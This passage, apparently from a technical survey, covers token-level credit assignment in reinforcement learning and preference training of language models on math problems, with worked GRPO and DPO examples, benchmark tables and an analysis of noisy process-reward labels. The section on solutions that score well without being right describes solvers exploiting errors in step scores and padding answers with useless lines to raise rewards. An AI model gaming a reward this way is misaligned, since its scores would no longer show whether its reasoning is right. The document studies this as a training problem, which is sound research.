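| Autoregressive DPO, single tokens | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | DPO | GSM8K +1.8, MATH500 +0.9 | Not stated |
| Autoregressive DPO, 256 parts | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | DPO | GSM8K +2.1, MATH500 +1.9 | 3 |

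## Experiments with online reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far used solutions that researchers collected before training. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new solutions throughout training. It attempts a batch of problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm updates the model before the next batch. Each solution still gets a single score, so the algorithm still has to divide the credit among tokens. However, some errors in assigning credit average out over fresh samples but persist in a fixed set.

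Training on solutions sampled from the current model helps even without finer-grained credit assignment. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions. One sampled every solution from the original model, and the other sampled them from the model as it trained. The two methods performed similarly early in training, but the second did much better later, once the model had changed more from the original.

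### GRPO and a group of four

The same paper introduced GRPO. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the reward from each partial solution. GRPO saves that expense by comparing solutions with each other. It samples $G$ solutions to one problem, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

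Every token of solution $i$ then gets the advantage $\hat A_i$. In the experiments below, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the model writes four solutions to 17 × 6 + 5. Solution A is right. Solutions B and C contain the wrong product and end in "117". Solution D has the right product but ends in "108". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each token in A gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each token in the other three gets −0.58. Where solutions share the same text up to and including a token, their contributions add up:

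| Tokens | Found in | Total advantage per token |
|---|---|---|
| "17 × 6 =" | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| "102, 102 + 5 =" | A, D | +1.15 |
| "107" | A | +1.73 |
| "108" | D | −0.58 |
| "112, 112 + 5 = 117" | B, C | −1.15 |

The updates to the shared opening cancel, as they do in DPO. The right product gains probability even though one of the two solutions containing it failed. But the correct addition "+ 5 = 117" is penalized as much as the wrong product before it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that when the only reward comes at the end, GRPO's advantage cannot depend on a token's position within a solution. If all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

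### What fresh samples average out

The theorem describes a single solution. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that GRPO's update, averaged over many samples and with large groups, points in the same direction as an update that uses each token's own advantage.

To see why, suppose that after "112, 112" the model writes "+" 90% of the time and "plus" 10% of the time, and that every continuation fails. Both tokens get the same negative advantage, $-a$. When the model writes "+", the update lowers the raw score of "+" by $0.1a$. When it writes "plus", the update lowers the score of "plus" and raises the score of "+" by $0.9a$. The average change in the score of "+" is $0.9\times(-0.1a)+0.1\times0.9a=0$, so the correct addition is not penalized on average, because no alternative would have done better.

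The general argument splits the expected reward of a token, measured against the success probability $V_0$ at the start of the solution, into two parts:

$$Q-V_0=(Q-V)+(V-V_0).$$

The second part is the same for every token the model could write at that point, so it cancels, just as the penalties on "+" and "plus" do. Only the token's own advantage, $Q-V$, remains.

A fixed set of pairs lacks this balance. If the only rejected solution that reaches this point contains "+", DPO pushes "+" down on every pass and no sample of "plus" pushes it back up. Even a large fixed set goes out of date as the model changes. Suppose nine in ten of its solutions contain "+", but training has lowered the model's probability of "+" to 70%. With the same penalty on every solution, the average change is then $0.9\times(-0.3a)+0.1\times0.7a=-0.2a$, so the probability of "+" keeps falling.

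The cancellation only holds on average. All eight attempts in a group may use "+" rather than "plus". In the ten-step example from the theory section, the signal from a correct first step equaled the noise only after about 235 attempts. Finer credit in online training therefore mainly reduces noise and doesn't have to correct a systematic error. It should speed up training and matter most for long solutions.

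Finer credit can also introduce a systematic error. If a method gives "plus" half the weight of "+", the average change in the example becomes $-0.045a$, and "+" loses probability for no good reason. A weight that depends only on the preceding text avoids this because it is the same for every candidate.

### Rollouts from intermediate steps

*DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision with GRPO. A trained reward model scored each step, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores for steps that ended at or after that token. This version did better on both test sets than GRPO with outcome rewards alone. However, a model can learn to exploit step scores.

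Rollouts measure a step's effect without a reward model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) kept PPO's training procedure but replaced its prediction network with rollouts. It ran nine rollouts after each step of a training solution and gave every token in a step that step's advantage.

The researchers trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and DPO-Positive for both models on both datasets, with a wider lead on MATH. The comparison with PPO is the most controlled because the two runs differed only in how they estimated success. The GRPO runs also differed in their penalty for drifting from the reference model, which was 30 times as strong after separate tuning.

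PPO performed worse than VinePPO even though it already gives tokens different advantages. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the predictions of PPO's value network against 256 rollouts per step. For most of training, the network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Evidently, it matters how accurate token-level credit is, as well as how fine-grained.

Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for the 7B model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time for the 7B model and a third of the time for the smaller one. It would probably save less time compared with GRPO, because GRPO doesn't train a prediction network.

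### Token entropy

Entropy takes almost no extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained only on the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy. Their baseline was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that, among other changes, drops the KL penalty and skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

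In more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", while parts of mathematical expressions often had very low entropy. The method therefore trains mostly on tokens that set the direction of the reasoning, and it may skip a wrong number that the model wrote confidently. The rule for success curves suggests that skipping such tokens does little harm, since a token that the model was nearly certain to write can't have lowered its chance of success by much.

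Entropy depends only on the preceding text, so this selection preserves the balance between "+" and "plus". Entropy doesn't show whether a token helped or hurt, a limitation that *EP-GRPO* (2026) points out in entropy-based methods generally. The final answer still determines the direction of each update.

The gains grew with model size. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B gained 11 points over DAPO and Qwen3-8B gained less than one. Training Qwen3-8B on only the other 80% of tokens made it much worse than the baseline.

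Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to exploration, because models trained on the top 20% kept more variety in their choices. These models also wrote longer answers. On AIME 2025, responses grew by 31% for Qwen3-32B and 71% for Qwen3-14B. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B's responses grew by 37% with almost no gain in accuracy. But either more exploration or longer answers could raise scores even if the method hadn't found the tokens that decided the outcome.

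### Influence on the final answer

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents OAR, a method that measures how much each token affects the answer. One version, OAR-P, replaces one token at a time with a blank placeholder and computes how far the model's probabilities for the final answer shift. The other, OAR-G, approximates this for all tokens at once by adding small random noise to their representations and taking a gradient.

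Both versions reduce the advantage of low-scoring tokens and increase that of high-scoring ones. They then rescale the weights to average 1, so the total credit in a solution stays the same.

A token that strongly influences the answer isn't necessarily the one that made it wrong. In "17 × 6 = 112, 112 + 5 = 117", blanking the first "112" leaves the second in place, and the model can still get 117 from it. The original mistake may therefore get a low score while its copy gets a high one. Li, Kang and colleagues tested the scores on correct solutions by replacing a token with the model's second choice and checking whether the final answer became wrong. Both versions of OAR identified more of the tokens that changed the answer this way than entropy did. Because the test used only correct solutions, it doesn't show how well OAR finds mistakes in wrong ones.

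On Qwen2.5-7B, OAR-P raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 9.4% with GRPO to 12.2%, and OAR-G raised it to 11.8%. OAR-P's updates took 4.2 times as long as GRPO's, and OAR-G's took 1.4 times as long, so OAR-G's approximation kept most of the gain with much faster updates than OAR-P.

The results depend heavily on how the weights treat low-scoring tokens. OAR-G scored 78.1% on MATH500 when the threshold for reducing a token's credit was 0.3, but 74.2% when it was 0.7, below plain GRPO's 75.8%. When OAR-G only increased tokens' credit, training became unstable and the score fell to 61.3%.

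### A second pass that sees the answer

OPPO, by Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, estimates success probabilities without extra rollouts. After the model has written a solution, it computes the probability of every token twice, once as usual and once with the correct answer $y^*$ in the prompt. A token that becomes less likely once the model knows the answer counts as evidence of failure. OPPO adds up this evidence as it moves through the solution:

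$$\ell_{t+1}=\ell_t+\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y^*,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad V_t=\sigma(\ell_t),\qquad A_t=V_{t+1}-V_t.$$

The sum $\ell_t$ represents the log-odds of success, and $V_t$ is the corresponding probability. OPPO's formula comes from Bayes' theorem, except that it divides by the token's ordinary probability instead of its probability in failed solutions. This approximation is most accurate when the solution is already likely to fail.

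If one of four sampled solutions is right, OPPO starts from a success probability of 1/3, which includes a small correction for groups with no right or no wrong answers. Suppose "112" is 20 times less likely when the model can see that the answer is 107. The odds of success then fall from 1:2 to 1:40 and the probability falls from 0.333 to 0.024, so "112" gets an advantage of −0.31. If a later token is also 20 times less likely, its advantage is only −0.023, because the probability of success was already down to 0.024.

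OPPO keeps only the size of this advantage and takes the sign from whether the final answer is correct. Without that rule, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 43.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 46.4% for GRPO and 49.5% for the full method. But when a model makes a mistake and later corrects it, OPPO rewards the mistake more than the harmless tokens around it, because the mistake's advantage is large in magnitude and the final answer is correct, whereas GRPO would reward them all equally.

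The gains were largest on long solutions, as expected from the argument about noise. On MATH500, OPPO raised accuracy from 88.5% to 89.2% for solutions of up to 256 tokens and from 52.0% to 62.8% for those longer than 1,024 tokens. The comparison is not exact, because each length group may contain different problems for each method. A version that uses a 32-billion-parameter model to compute the probabilities did better still, but part of that improvement may come from learning from a stronger model.

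### Attention patterns

When a language model writes a token, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, look for two patterns in these weights. The first is that the model attends to tokens further back than usual when it starts a new phrase. The second is that many later tokens attend to certain earlier ones, such as those in a definition or an intermediate result.

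Their training method multiplies the advantage of the selected tokens by 1.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The version that usually did best uses both patterns. When an influential token is almost fully predictable from the words before it, this version gives part of that token's bonus to the earlier token that introduced it. Computing the attention weights takes one extra pass through each solution.

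Li, Dong and colleagues also gave the bonus to the 40% of tokens with the lowest scores. This lowered the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base by 6.8 points, from 77.1% with plain GRPO to 70.3%. Giving the bonus to the top 40% raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, to 79.7%.

### AIME and easier test sets

The tables below compare each method with the baseline from the same paper, which is DAPO for entropy selection and GRPO for the others. The OPPO scores are for the version in which the model computes its own probabilities, and the scores for the attention method are for the version that combines both patterns. The tables omit VinePPO because Kazemnejad and colleagues present its accuracy mainly in graphs.

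| Method | Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy selection | Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% |
| Entropy selection | Qwen3-14B | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% |
| Entropy selection | Qwen3-32B | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% |
| OAR-P | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.5% → 15.2% | 9.4% → 12.2% |
| OAR-P | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.2% → 33.5% | 12.2% → 14.5% |
| OPPO | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 46.4% → 49.5% | – |
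| OPPO | Phi-4-mini | 12.0% → 15.3% | – |
| Attention | Qwen3-4B-Base, short context | 8.4% → 10.7% | 5.2% → 7.8% |
| Attention | Qwen3-4B-Base, long context | 19.5% → 22.0% | 16.1% → 19.9% |
| Attention | Qwen3-8B-Base, short context | 9.3% → 11.4% | 7.3% → 12.3% |

All 18 scores rose, but 12 of the gains were one problem or less. Three of the four largest gains on AIME 2024 and 2025 combined came from entropy selection on the two larger Qwen3 models. Those models wrote answers of roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, whereas the OAR models and the short-context attention models were limited to about 1,000. That limit alone could make their AIME scores low.

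| Method | Model | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy selection | Qwen3-8B | – | 89.2% → 89.7% |
| Entropy selection | Qwen3-14B | – | 92.2% → 93.6% |
| Entropy selection | Qwen3-32B | – | 94.4% → 94.9% |
| OAR-P | Qwen2.5-7B | 90.5% → 92.0% | 75.8% → 78.4% |
| OAR-P | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.2% → 92.7% | 80.8% → 83.8% |
| OPPO | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 91.4% → 93.0% | 72.8% → 76.0% |
| OPPO | Phi-4-mini | 89.8% → 91.4% | 75.0% → 78.2% |
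| Attention | Qwen3-4B-Base, short context | – | 74.2% → 75.8% |
| Attention | Qwen3-4B-Base, long context | – | 81.0% → 82.9% |
| Attention | Qwen3-8B-Base, short context | – | 77.1% → 79.7% |

The gains are steadier on these easier sets, at about 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.5 to 3.2 points on MATH500. Entropy selection gained least on MATH500, where its baselines already scored around 90% or more.

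### Several methods under one baseline

Two of these papers include a control that the cDPO experiments lacked. The control gives tokens random weights to test whether uneven credit alone would raise scores.

| Credit | AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500, Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 13.5% | 9.3% | 75.8% | 77.1% |
| Random | 13.2% | 8.9% | 75.2% | 77.4% |
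| Entropy | 14.4% | 8.7% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| The paper's own method | 15.2% | 11.4% | 78.4% | 79.7% |

The Qwen2.5-7B scores come from the OAR experiments and the Qwen3-8B-Base scores from the attention experiments, both with short answers. Assigning credit at random made almost no difference in either, so the gains from the papers' own methods probably depend on which tokens they chose. In both papers, giving high-entropy tokens extra credit helped a little on MATH500 but not reliably on AIME. This is consistent with the small gain that Wang and colleagues found for their 8B model, although they dropped the other tokens instead.

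Random credit did help in one case. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 52.6% to 55.0%, while the attention method reached 63.1%. A gain of two or three points over GRPO on a puzzle like this would therefore be weak evidence that a method had found the right tokens.

*Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) compares a wider range of credit methods on top of GRPO, including its own, HARA. All of them improved on GRPO on average, but some lowered individual scores. Entropy-based credit lowered the score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH500. GRPO-λ, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a way to estimate token advantages from log-probabilities without a prediction network, lowered the score of Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. HARA did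 best on average, and its token-level version beat its sequence-level version on most datasets and models.

In all three comparisons, the method the paper proposed did best. Its developers had more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals, so the gaps between finer-grained methods are less reliable than the finding that assigning credit at random doesn't help on mathematics tests.

Finer credit assignment may also replace some of the sampling. The method in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) uses a single solution per problem and weights each token by how much its predicted probabilities change with hindsight. Over 100 training steps, it beat GRPO with groups of eight on mathematics at all three model sizes tested, and the Qwen3-8B run was 1.21 times as fast. GRPO did better on code and on a set of simulated household tasks. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Level Policy Optimization*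 that their method converges in half the time GRPO and DAPO need. If finer credit mainly reduces noise, we would expect such gains in speed.

### Sequence-level ratios in GSPO

While these methods make the advantage finer, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, make another part of GRPO coarser. For efficiency, developers usually generate a large batch of solutions and split it into several updates. After the first update the model has changed, so the remaining solutions come from an older version of it. GRPO corrects for this with an importance ratio at each token:

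$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio multiplies the token's gradient. If it moves too far from 1 in the direction of the update, GRPO drops the token from that update, which is called clipping. GSPO replaces the separate ratios with their geometric mean over the whole solution:

$$s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}w_t\right)^{1/T}.$$

An importance ratio corrects for old data only when averaged over many samples, but GRPO samples only one token at each position. Zheng and colleagues argue that the ratios therefore add noise, which builds up over long solutions and can make training collapse irreversibly.

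The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts chosen for a given solution changed after a single update, which made the token ratios fluctuate widely. GRPO needed a workaround to train this model properly. GSPO trained it stably without the workaround and achieved higher scores on AIME 2024 for the same amount of computation.

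Suppose a correct solution has 200 tokens, and the importance ratio is 2 at one token and 1 at the rest. With the clipping limits used in these experiments, GRPO clips that one token and trains on the other 199. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, $2^{1/200} \approx 1.0035$, which exceeds its much tighter limit of 1.0004, so it clips the whole solution. In the experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned more efficiently.

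GRPO and GSPO both give every token in a response the same advantage, so neither identifies which tokens deserve credit. With completely fresh samples, every ratio is 1 and the two methods make the same update. Zheng and colleagues also describe a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps the sequence-level ratio but allows a different advantage for each token. This variant could combine GSPO's stability with token-level credit from rollouts or any other source.

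*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a shared ratio obscures how much credit each token deserves, and *HISPO* (2026) proposes ratios for segments of a solution as a compromise. But a token's ratio only measures how much its probability has changed since the model generated it, so a harmless comma can have a larger ratio than an incorrect multiplication result.

GSPO's performance may not depend on weighting by the sequence-level ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with a close variant of GSPO, once with this weight and once without it. Both runs clipped whole solutions, and their learning curves mostly overlapped.

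## Errors and expense of token labels

Finer credit can only help if the token labels are roughly right. Rollouts are the most direct way to get such labels, but each one is an estimate from a limited sample. When the true success probability is near 0.6, the difference between two estimates from 64 rollouts each has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{64}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{64}}\approx0.087.$$

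Labels from 64 rollouts are precise enough to show which tokens ruined a solution, since a fatal error lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0. But they miss most of the small gains that add up to a correct solution, such as the 0.03 increase from a correct first step in the ten-step example. Measuring that gain with a standard error half its size would take about 2,000 rollouts on each side of the step.

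### False alarms in a long solution

Ko and colleagues allow for sampling error by requiring a fall of 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors before they count a token as a cliff. The extra 0.1 makes this much stricter than an ordinary test at 95% confidence. But the search repeats the test at every token, so even rare false alarms accumulate.

Suppose the success probability stays at exactly 0.5 throughout a solution, so that no token does any harm. A false alarm then needs at least 16 more successes in the 64 rollouts before a token than in the 64 after it. Chance alone produces such a gap at about 0.3% of tokens, or nearly once in a 300-token solution. The same binomial calculation for other cases gives:

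| Constant success probability | Base threshold | False alarms per token | False alarms per 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.007% | 0.02 |

Real solutions often stay near 0 or 1 for long stretches, where false alarms are rare. But Ko and colleagues found only 709 cliff tokens in 1,610 solutions, an average of 0.44 per solution, so noise could still account for a sizeable share of them.

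Raising the base threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves only 202 cliffs and almost eliminates false alarms, but it also removes real falls of moderate size. Ko and colleagues kept 0.1 because, in a preliminary analysis, 0.2 missed many tokens that had clearly triggered a failure. At 0.2, the three Llama models kept 34% to 42% of their cliffs, the Qwen3 models 19% to 30%, and Gemma-3-4B only 13%. The Llama models also had the clearest results when the researchers ran fresh rollouts before and after the first cliff, so a larger share of their cliffs is probably real.

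Across GSM1K and MATH500, the success rate in those fresh rollouts fell by an average of 0.24 in wrong solutions but only 0.12 in correct ones. It barely changed in two groups of correct solutions, going from 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen3-8B on GSM1K and from 0.62 to 0.61 for Qwen3-4B on MATH500. Milder cliffs should be more common in correct solutions, but a drop had to be at least 0.18 to be detected as a cliff, so an average of 0.12 means that noise must have inflated many of the original measurements.

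One fix that takes little compute would be to run a second batch of rollouts at each flagged token and keep only the tokens where the fall appears again. At a constant probability of 0.5, this would reduce false alarms from 0.3% of tokens to about 0.001%, but it would also discard some real cliffs close to the threshold.

### Labels that depend on who finishes the solution

More rollouts reduce random error, but the label still depends on the model that generates them, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a correct step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), distinguishes whether a step is correct from how likely a given model is to reach the right answer after it. Rollout labels tend to merge the two.

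When a model trains on its own solutions, it is often useful for a token's label to reflect how likely that model is to reach the correct answer from that point. Phi-4's single-token pairs, for instance, taught the model to prefer the valid method that it carried out more reliably. Because these labels depend on the model, they cause errors when the rollouts come from a different model, when training has changed the model since the rollouts, or when someone takes a label to mean that the mathematics is right or wrong.

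Developers of process reward models, which score each step of a solution, usually want to know whether each step is correct. A common shortcut is to run eight completions from the end of a step and label the step correct if at least one reaches the right answer. In the problem 17 × 6 + 5, about 5% of completions still succeed after the wrong product "112". The rule would therefore label this mistake as correct 34% of the time with eight completions, and 96% of the time with 64. On a hard problem where only 10% of completions succeed after a correct step, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the rule labels the correct step as wrong.

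*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout labels with human judgments of the same steps. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% across the seven Qwen2.5 models used to write the completions. Bigger models did not always give better labels. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. *SCAN* (2025) also attributes errors in rollout labels mainly to the limits of the model that completes the solutions.

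Self-correction is the easier of the two problems to fix. Xie and colleagues had another language model read each successful completion and discount it if a later step explicitly corrected the step being tested. Agreement with people rose for all seven models, to between 66.7% and 71.0%, but about three in ten labels were still wrong by the human standard. A failed completion is harder to interpret because the earlier step may not have caused the failure.

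A reward model trained on uncorrected rollout labels reproduced both errors. In one solution, it gave a correct conversion of a base-3 number only 40 out of 100. In another, it gave 89 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37.

### Rollouts compared with model judges and people

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested how much the source of the labels matters. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with rollouts and once with a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged every step. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels, and a third on about 264,000 human-labelled solutions.

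The test was ProcessBench, where the task is to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one, and is low if either accuracy is low. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH consist of harder competition problems.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
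|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels gave the best result on grade-school problems and by far the worst on the hardest ones. On OlympiadBench, the reward model trained on them classified only 41% of the error-free solutions as error-free, compared with 97% for the one trained on the judge's labels. One would expect this if completions on hard problems often fail after correct steps. The comparison between rollouts and the judge is cleaner than comparisons with the human labels, which covered different solutions, all to MATH problems.

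The order reversed when Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of eight solutions by final answer. Accuracy averaged 65.9% with rollout labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels. A simple majority vote beat all three at 66.2%. Labels that locate mistakes poorly can still help choose answers reasonably well, so better final answers are weak evidence of accurate credit assignment.

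Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic sources by keeping only solutions for which rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, but training on it worked as well as training on all of the judge's labels. The final 7B reward model, trained on 1.5 million solutions filtered this way, averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench. It scored well above the model trained on human labels, but it was trained on nearly six times as much data.

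Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one successful completion before calling a step correct, and performance fell as the requirement rose. A stricter rule would catch more mistakes like "112", but it also labels correct steps as wrong when the model rarely completes the solution from them. Zhang's study tests whether reward models find errors, not whether a solver learns from them, so for training a solver it is mainly a warning about using step labels on difficult problems.

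### What wrong labels do to training

Random mistakes in labels add noise to the gradient. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses this for reward models that read images as well as text. Suppose a step is truly correct with probability $q$, given everything the reward model can see, and each label flips at random with probability $\eta$. For a model that already predicts $q$ perfectly, the average squared gradient is proportional to

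$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta.$$

Such a model has nothing left to learn, so all of this is noise. For an obviously correct step with $q=0.99$, flipping 10% of the labels increases the noise roughly elevenfold, from about 0.01 with clean labels to 0.106.

Actual rollout errors are not random, though. The same paper argues that a "correct" label on a step with a very low success rate acts like a reversed label, because the few successes often come from later self-correction. Zhang and colleagues found that labelling such steps as incorrect also hurts. Leaving them out of training may be safer than using either label.

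The online experiments also showed that consistently wrong labels do more harm than noisy ones. Random token weights barely changed mathematics scores, but giving extra credit to the tokens with the lowest attention scores lowered accuracy by more than giving it to the highest-scoring tokens raised it. The harm from systematically wrong token labels can therefore exceed the benefit of good ones.

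### Solutions that score well without being right

A solver trained on step scores can learn to exploit errors in those scores, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Choosing the highest-scoring solution from a batch also favours solutions with mistakenly high scores, though more mildly, and Xie and colleagues measured this effect. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each test problem, and a reward model picked the one with the highest average step score.

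| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, always taking the most probable token | 72.7% |
| Reward model trained on raw rollout labels | 71.5% |
| Reward model trained after discounting self-corrections | 74.7% |
| Reward model trained after further rounds of relabelling | 75.9% |
| Majority vote | 75.8% |

With raw labels, picking the highest-scoring of eight sampled solutions was less accurate than generating a single greedy solution. Part of the gap may be because randomly sampled solutions tend to be less accurate than greedy ones, but selection with the cleaner labels made up the loss using the same kind of sample. Even the best reward model only matched a majority vote. Xie and colleagues did not train a solver on these scores, which would put much stronger optimization pressure on them.

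The way a method combines line scores can also reward padding. If the reward is the sum of the scores, ten true but useless lines scored 0.9 each add 9 points, while a wrong final line loses at most 1 point. Averaging the scores reduces the incentive to pad but does not remove it, because correct filler still raises the average of a solution that contains a bad step. Rewarding each line for the change it makes in the probability of success removes the incentive if the estimates are accurate, because a useless line leaves that probability unchanged.

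Wrong steps can be harder to detect when a solution still reaches the right answer. A 7B reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on an older set of rollout labels found the mistake in 9.6% of such solutions to MATH problems and 1.2% of those to Omni-MATH problems. The version trained on human labels found it in 50.0% and 28.2%. Using the first model's scores as rewards would do little to penalize faulty reasoning that led to a right answer. In four other public reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. This suggests that their scores often depended more on the answer than on the reasoning, in which case they would add little to an ordinary answer check.

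### Limiting the influence of a bad token label

One way to limit the effect of wrong token labels is to keep the reliable label for the whole response and let token labels adjust it only slightly, as *T-REG* does (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The method instructs the model to rewrite its own response, once to make it better and once to make it worse. It then compares the probability of each original token under the two instructions to get a token score $\hat r_t$ between −0.5 and 0.5. A term added to the DPO loss favours tokens with high scores.

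Working out the gradient shows how little the token scores can do. With strength $\alpha$, the factor on each token becomes

$$\beta\sigma(-m)\,(1+\alpha\hat r_t)\quad\text{for the chosen response},\qquad -\beta\sigma(-m)\,(1-\alpha\hat r_t)\quad\text{for the rejected one}.$$

The largest $\alpha$ that the researchers tried was 0.5, so a token score changes the factor by at most 25%. In the arithmetic example, the mistaken "112" could go from −0.05 to −0.0625, and each token of the correct addition from −0.05 to −0.0375. This limit prevents a wrong score from turning a penalty into a reward, but it also means that the correct addition keeps most of its penalty even when its tokens are scored correctly.

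With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 from 47.0% under DPO to 50.8%. A rival method that trains only on tokens selected by automatic scores reached 48.5%. When Zhou and colleagues applied the rival method to Gemma-2-9B, the model degenerated, and extensive tuning did not produce reasonable results. Wrong token scores may not have caused that failure. Zhou and colleagues note that no benchmark for the accuracy of token rewards existed at the time, so they could check their own scores on only a few examples.

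### PORT and flipped preferences

PORT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, addresses noise in the labels of whole response pairs rather than individual tokens. It assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are swapped in some pairs, and uses token weights to limit the damage.

The damage from flipped pairs is easy to calculate for DPO. Suppose a share $\eta$ of otherwise similar pairs is flipped. A correctly labelled pair pushes the tokens of the better response up with factor $\beta\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of that response. A flipped pair pushes them down with factor $\beta\sigma(m)$. Because $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the average is

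$$\beta\big[(1-\eta)\,\sigma(-m)-\eta\,\sigma(m)\big]=\beta\big[\sigma(-m)-\eta\big].$$

The difference from training on clean labels is $-\beta\eta$, and it does not shrink as the model learns. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of difference, taken over the full gradient, the gradient bias. With $\beta=0.1$ and 30% of pairs flipped, the initial factor falls from 0.05 to 0.02. It reaches zero at a margin of about 0.85, beyond which the flipped pairs outweigh the correct ones. A large model can still lower its loss by memorizing individual flipped pairs.

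Weighting can reduce the bias from flipped pairs, but it also distorts what the model learns from clean ones. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound for each effect and minimize their sum. Let $\delta_t=a_t^w-a_t^l$ be the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios at position $t$. The best weight is then

$$w_t^*\propto e^{-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two effects. A position gets a low weight if its pair is likely to be flipped and its gradient is large, since an update there would be strong and probably wrong.

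Neither quantity is available cheaply in practice. Nobody knows which pairs are flipped, and computing a separate gradient for every token is expensive. PORT therefore ranks all tokens in a training batch by their probability under the current model. With $F_t^w$ and $F_t^l$ as the percentile ranks of the chosen and rejected tokens at position $t$, written as fractions, the weight is

$$w_t=1.5\,e^{-0.3\,(F_t^l-F_t^w)}.$$

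The weight is 1.25 if the rejected token ranks at 0.9 and the chosen one at 0.3, and 1.80 if the ranks are reversed. The calculation uses probabilities that DPO already computes. Over 8,752 tokens, the difference in rank had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, the gradient size multiplied by the noise level, so it explains only about a fifth of the variation in that quantity.

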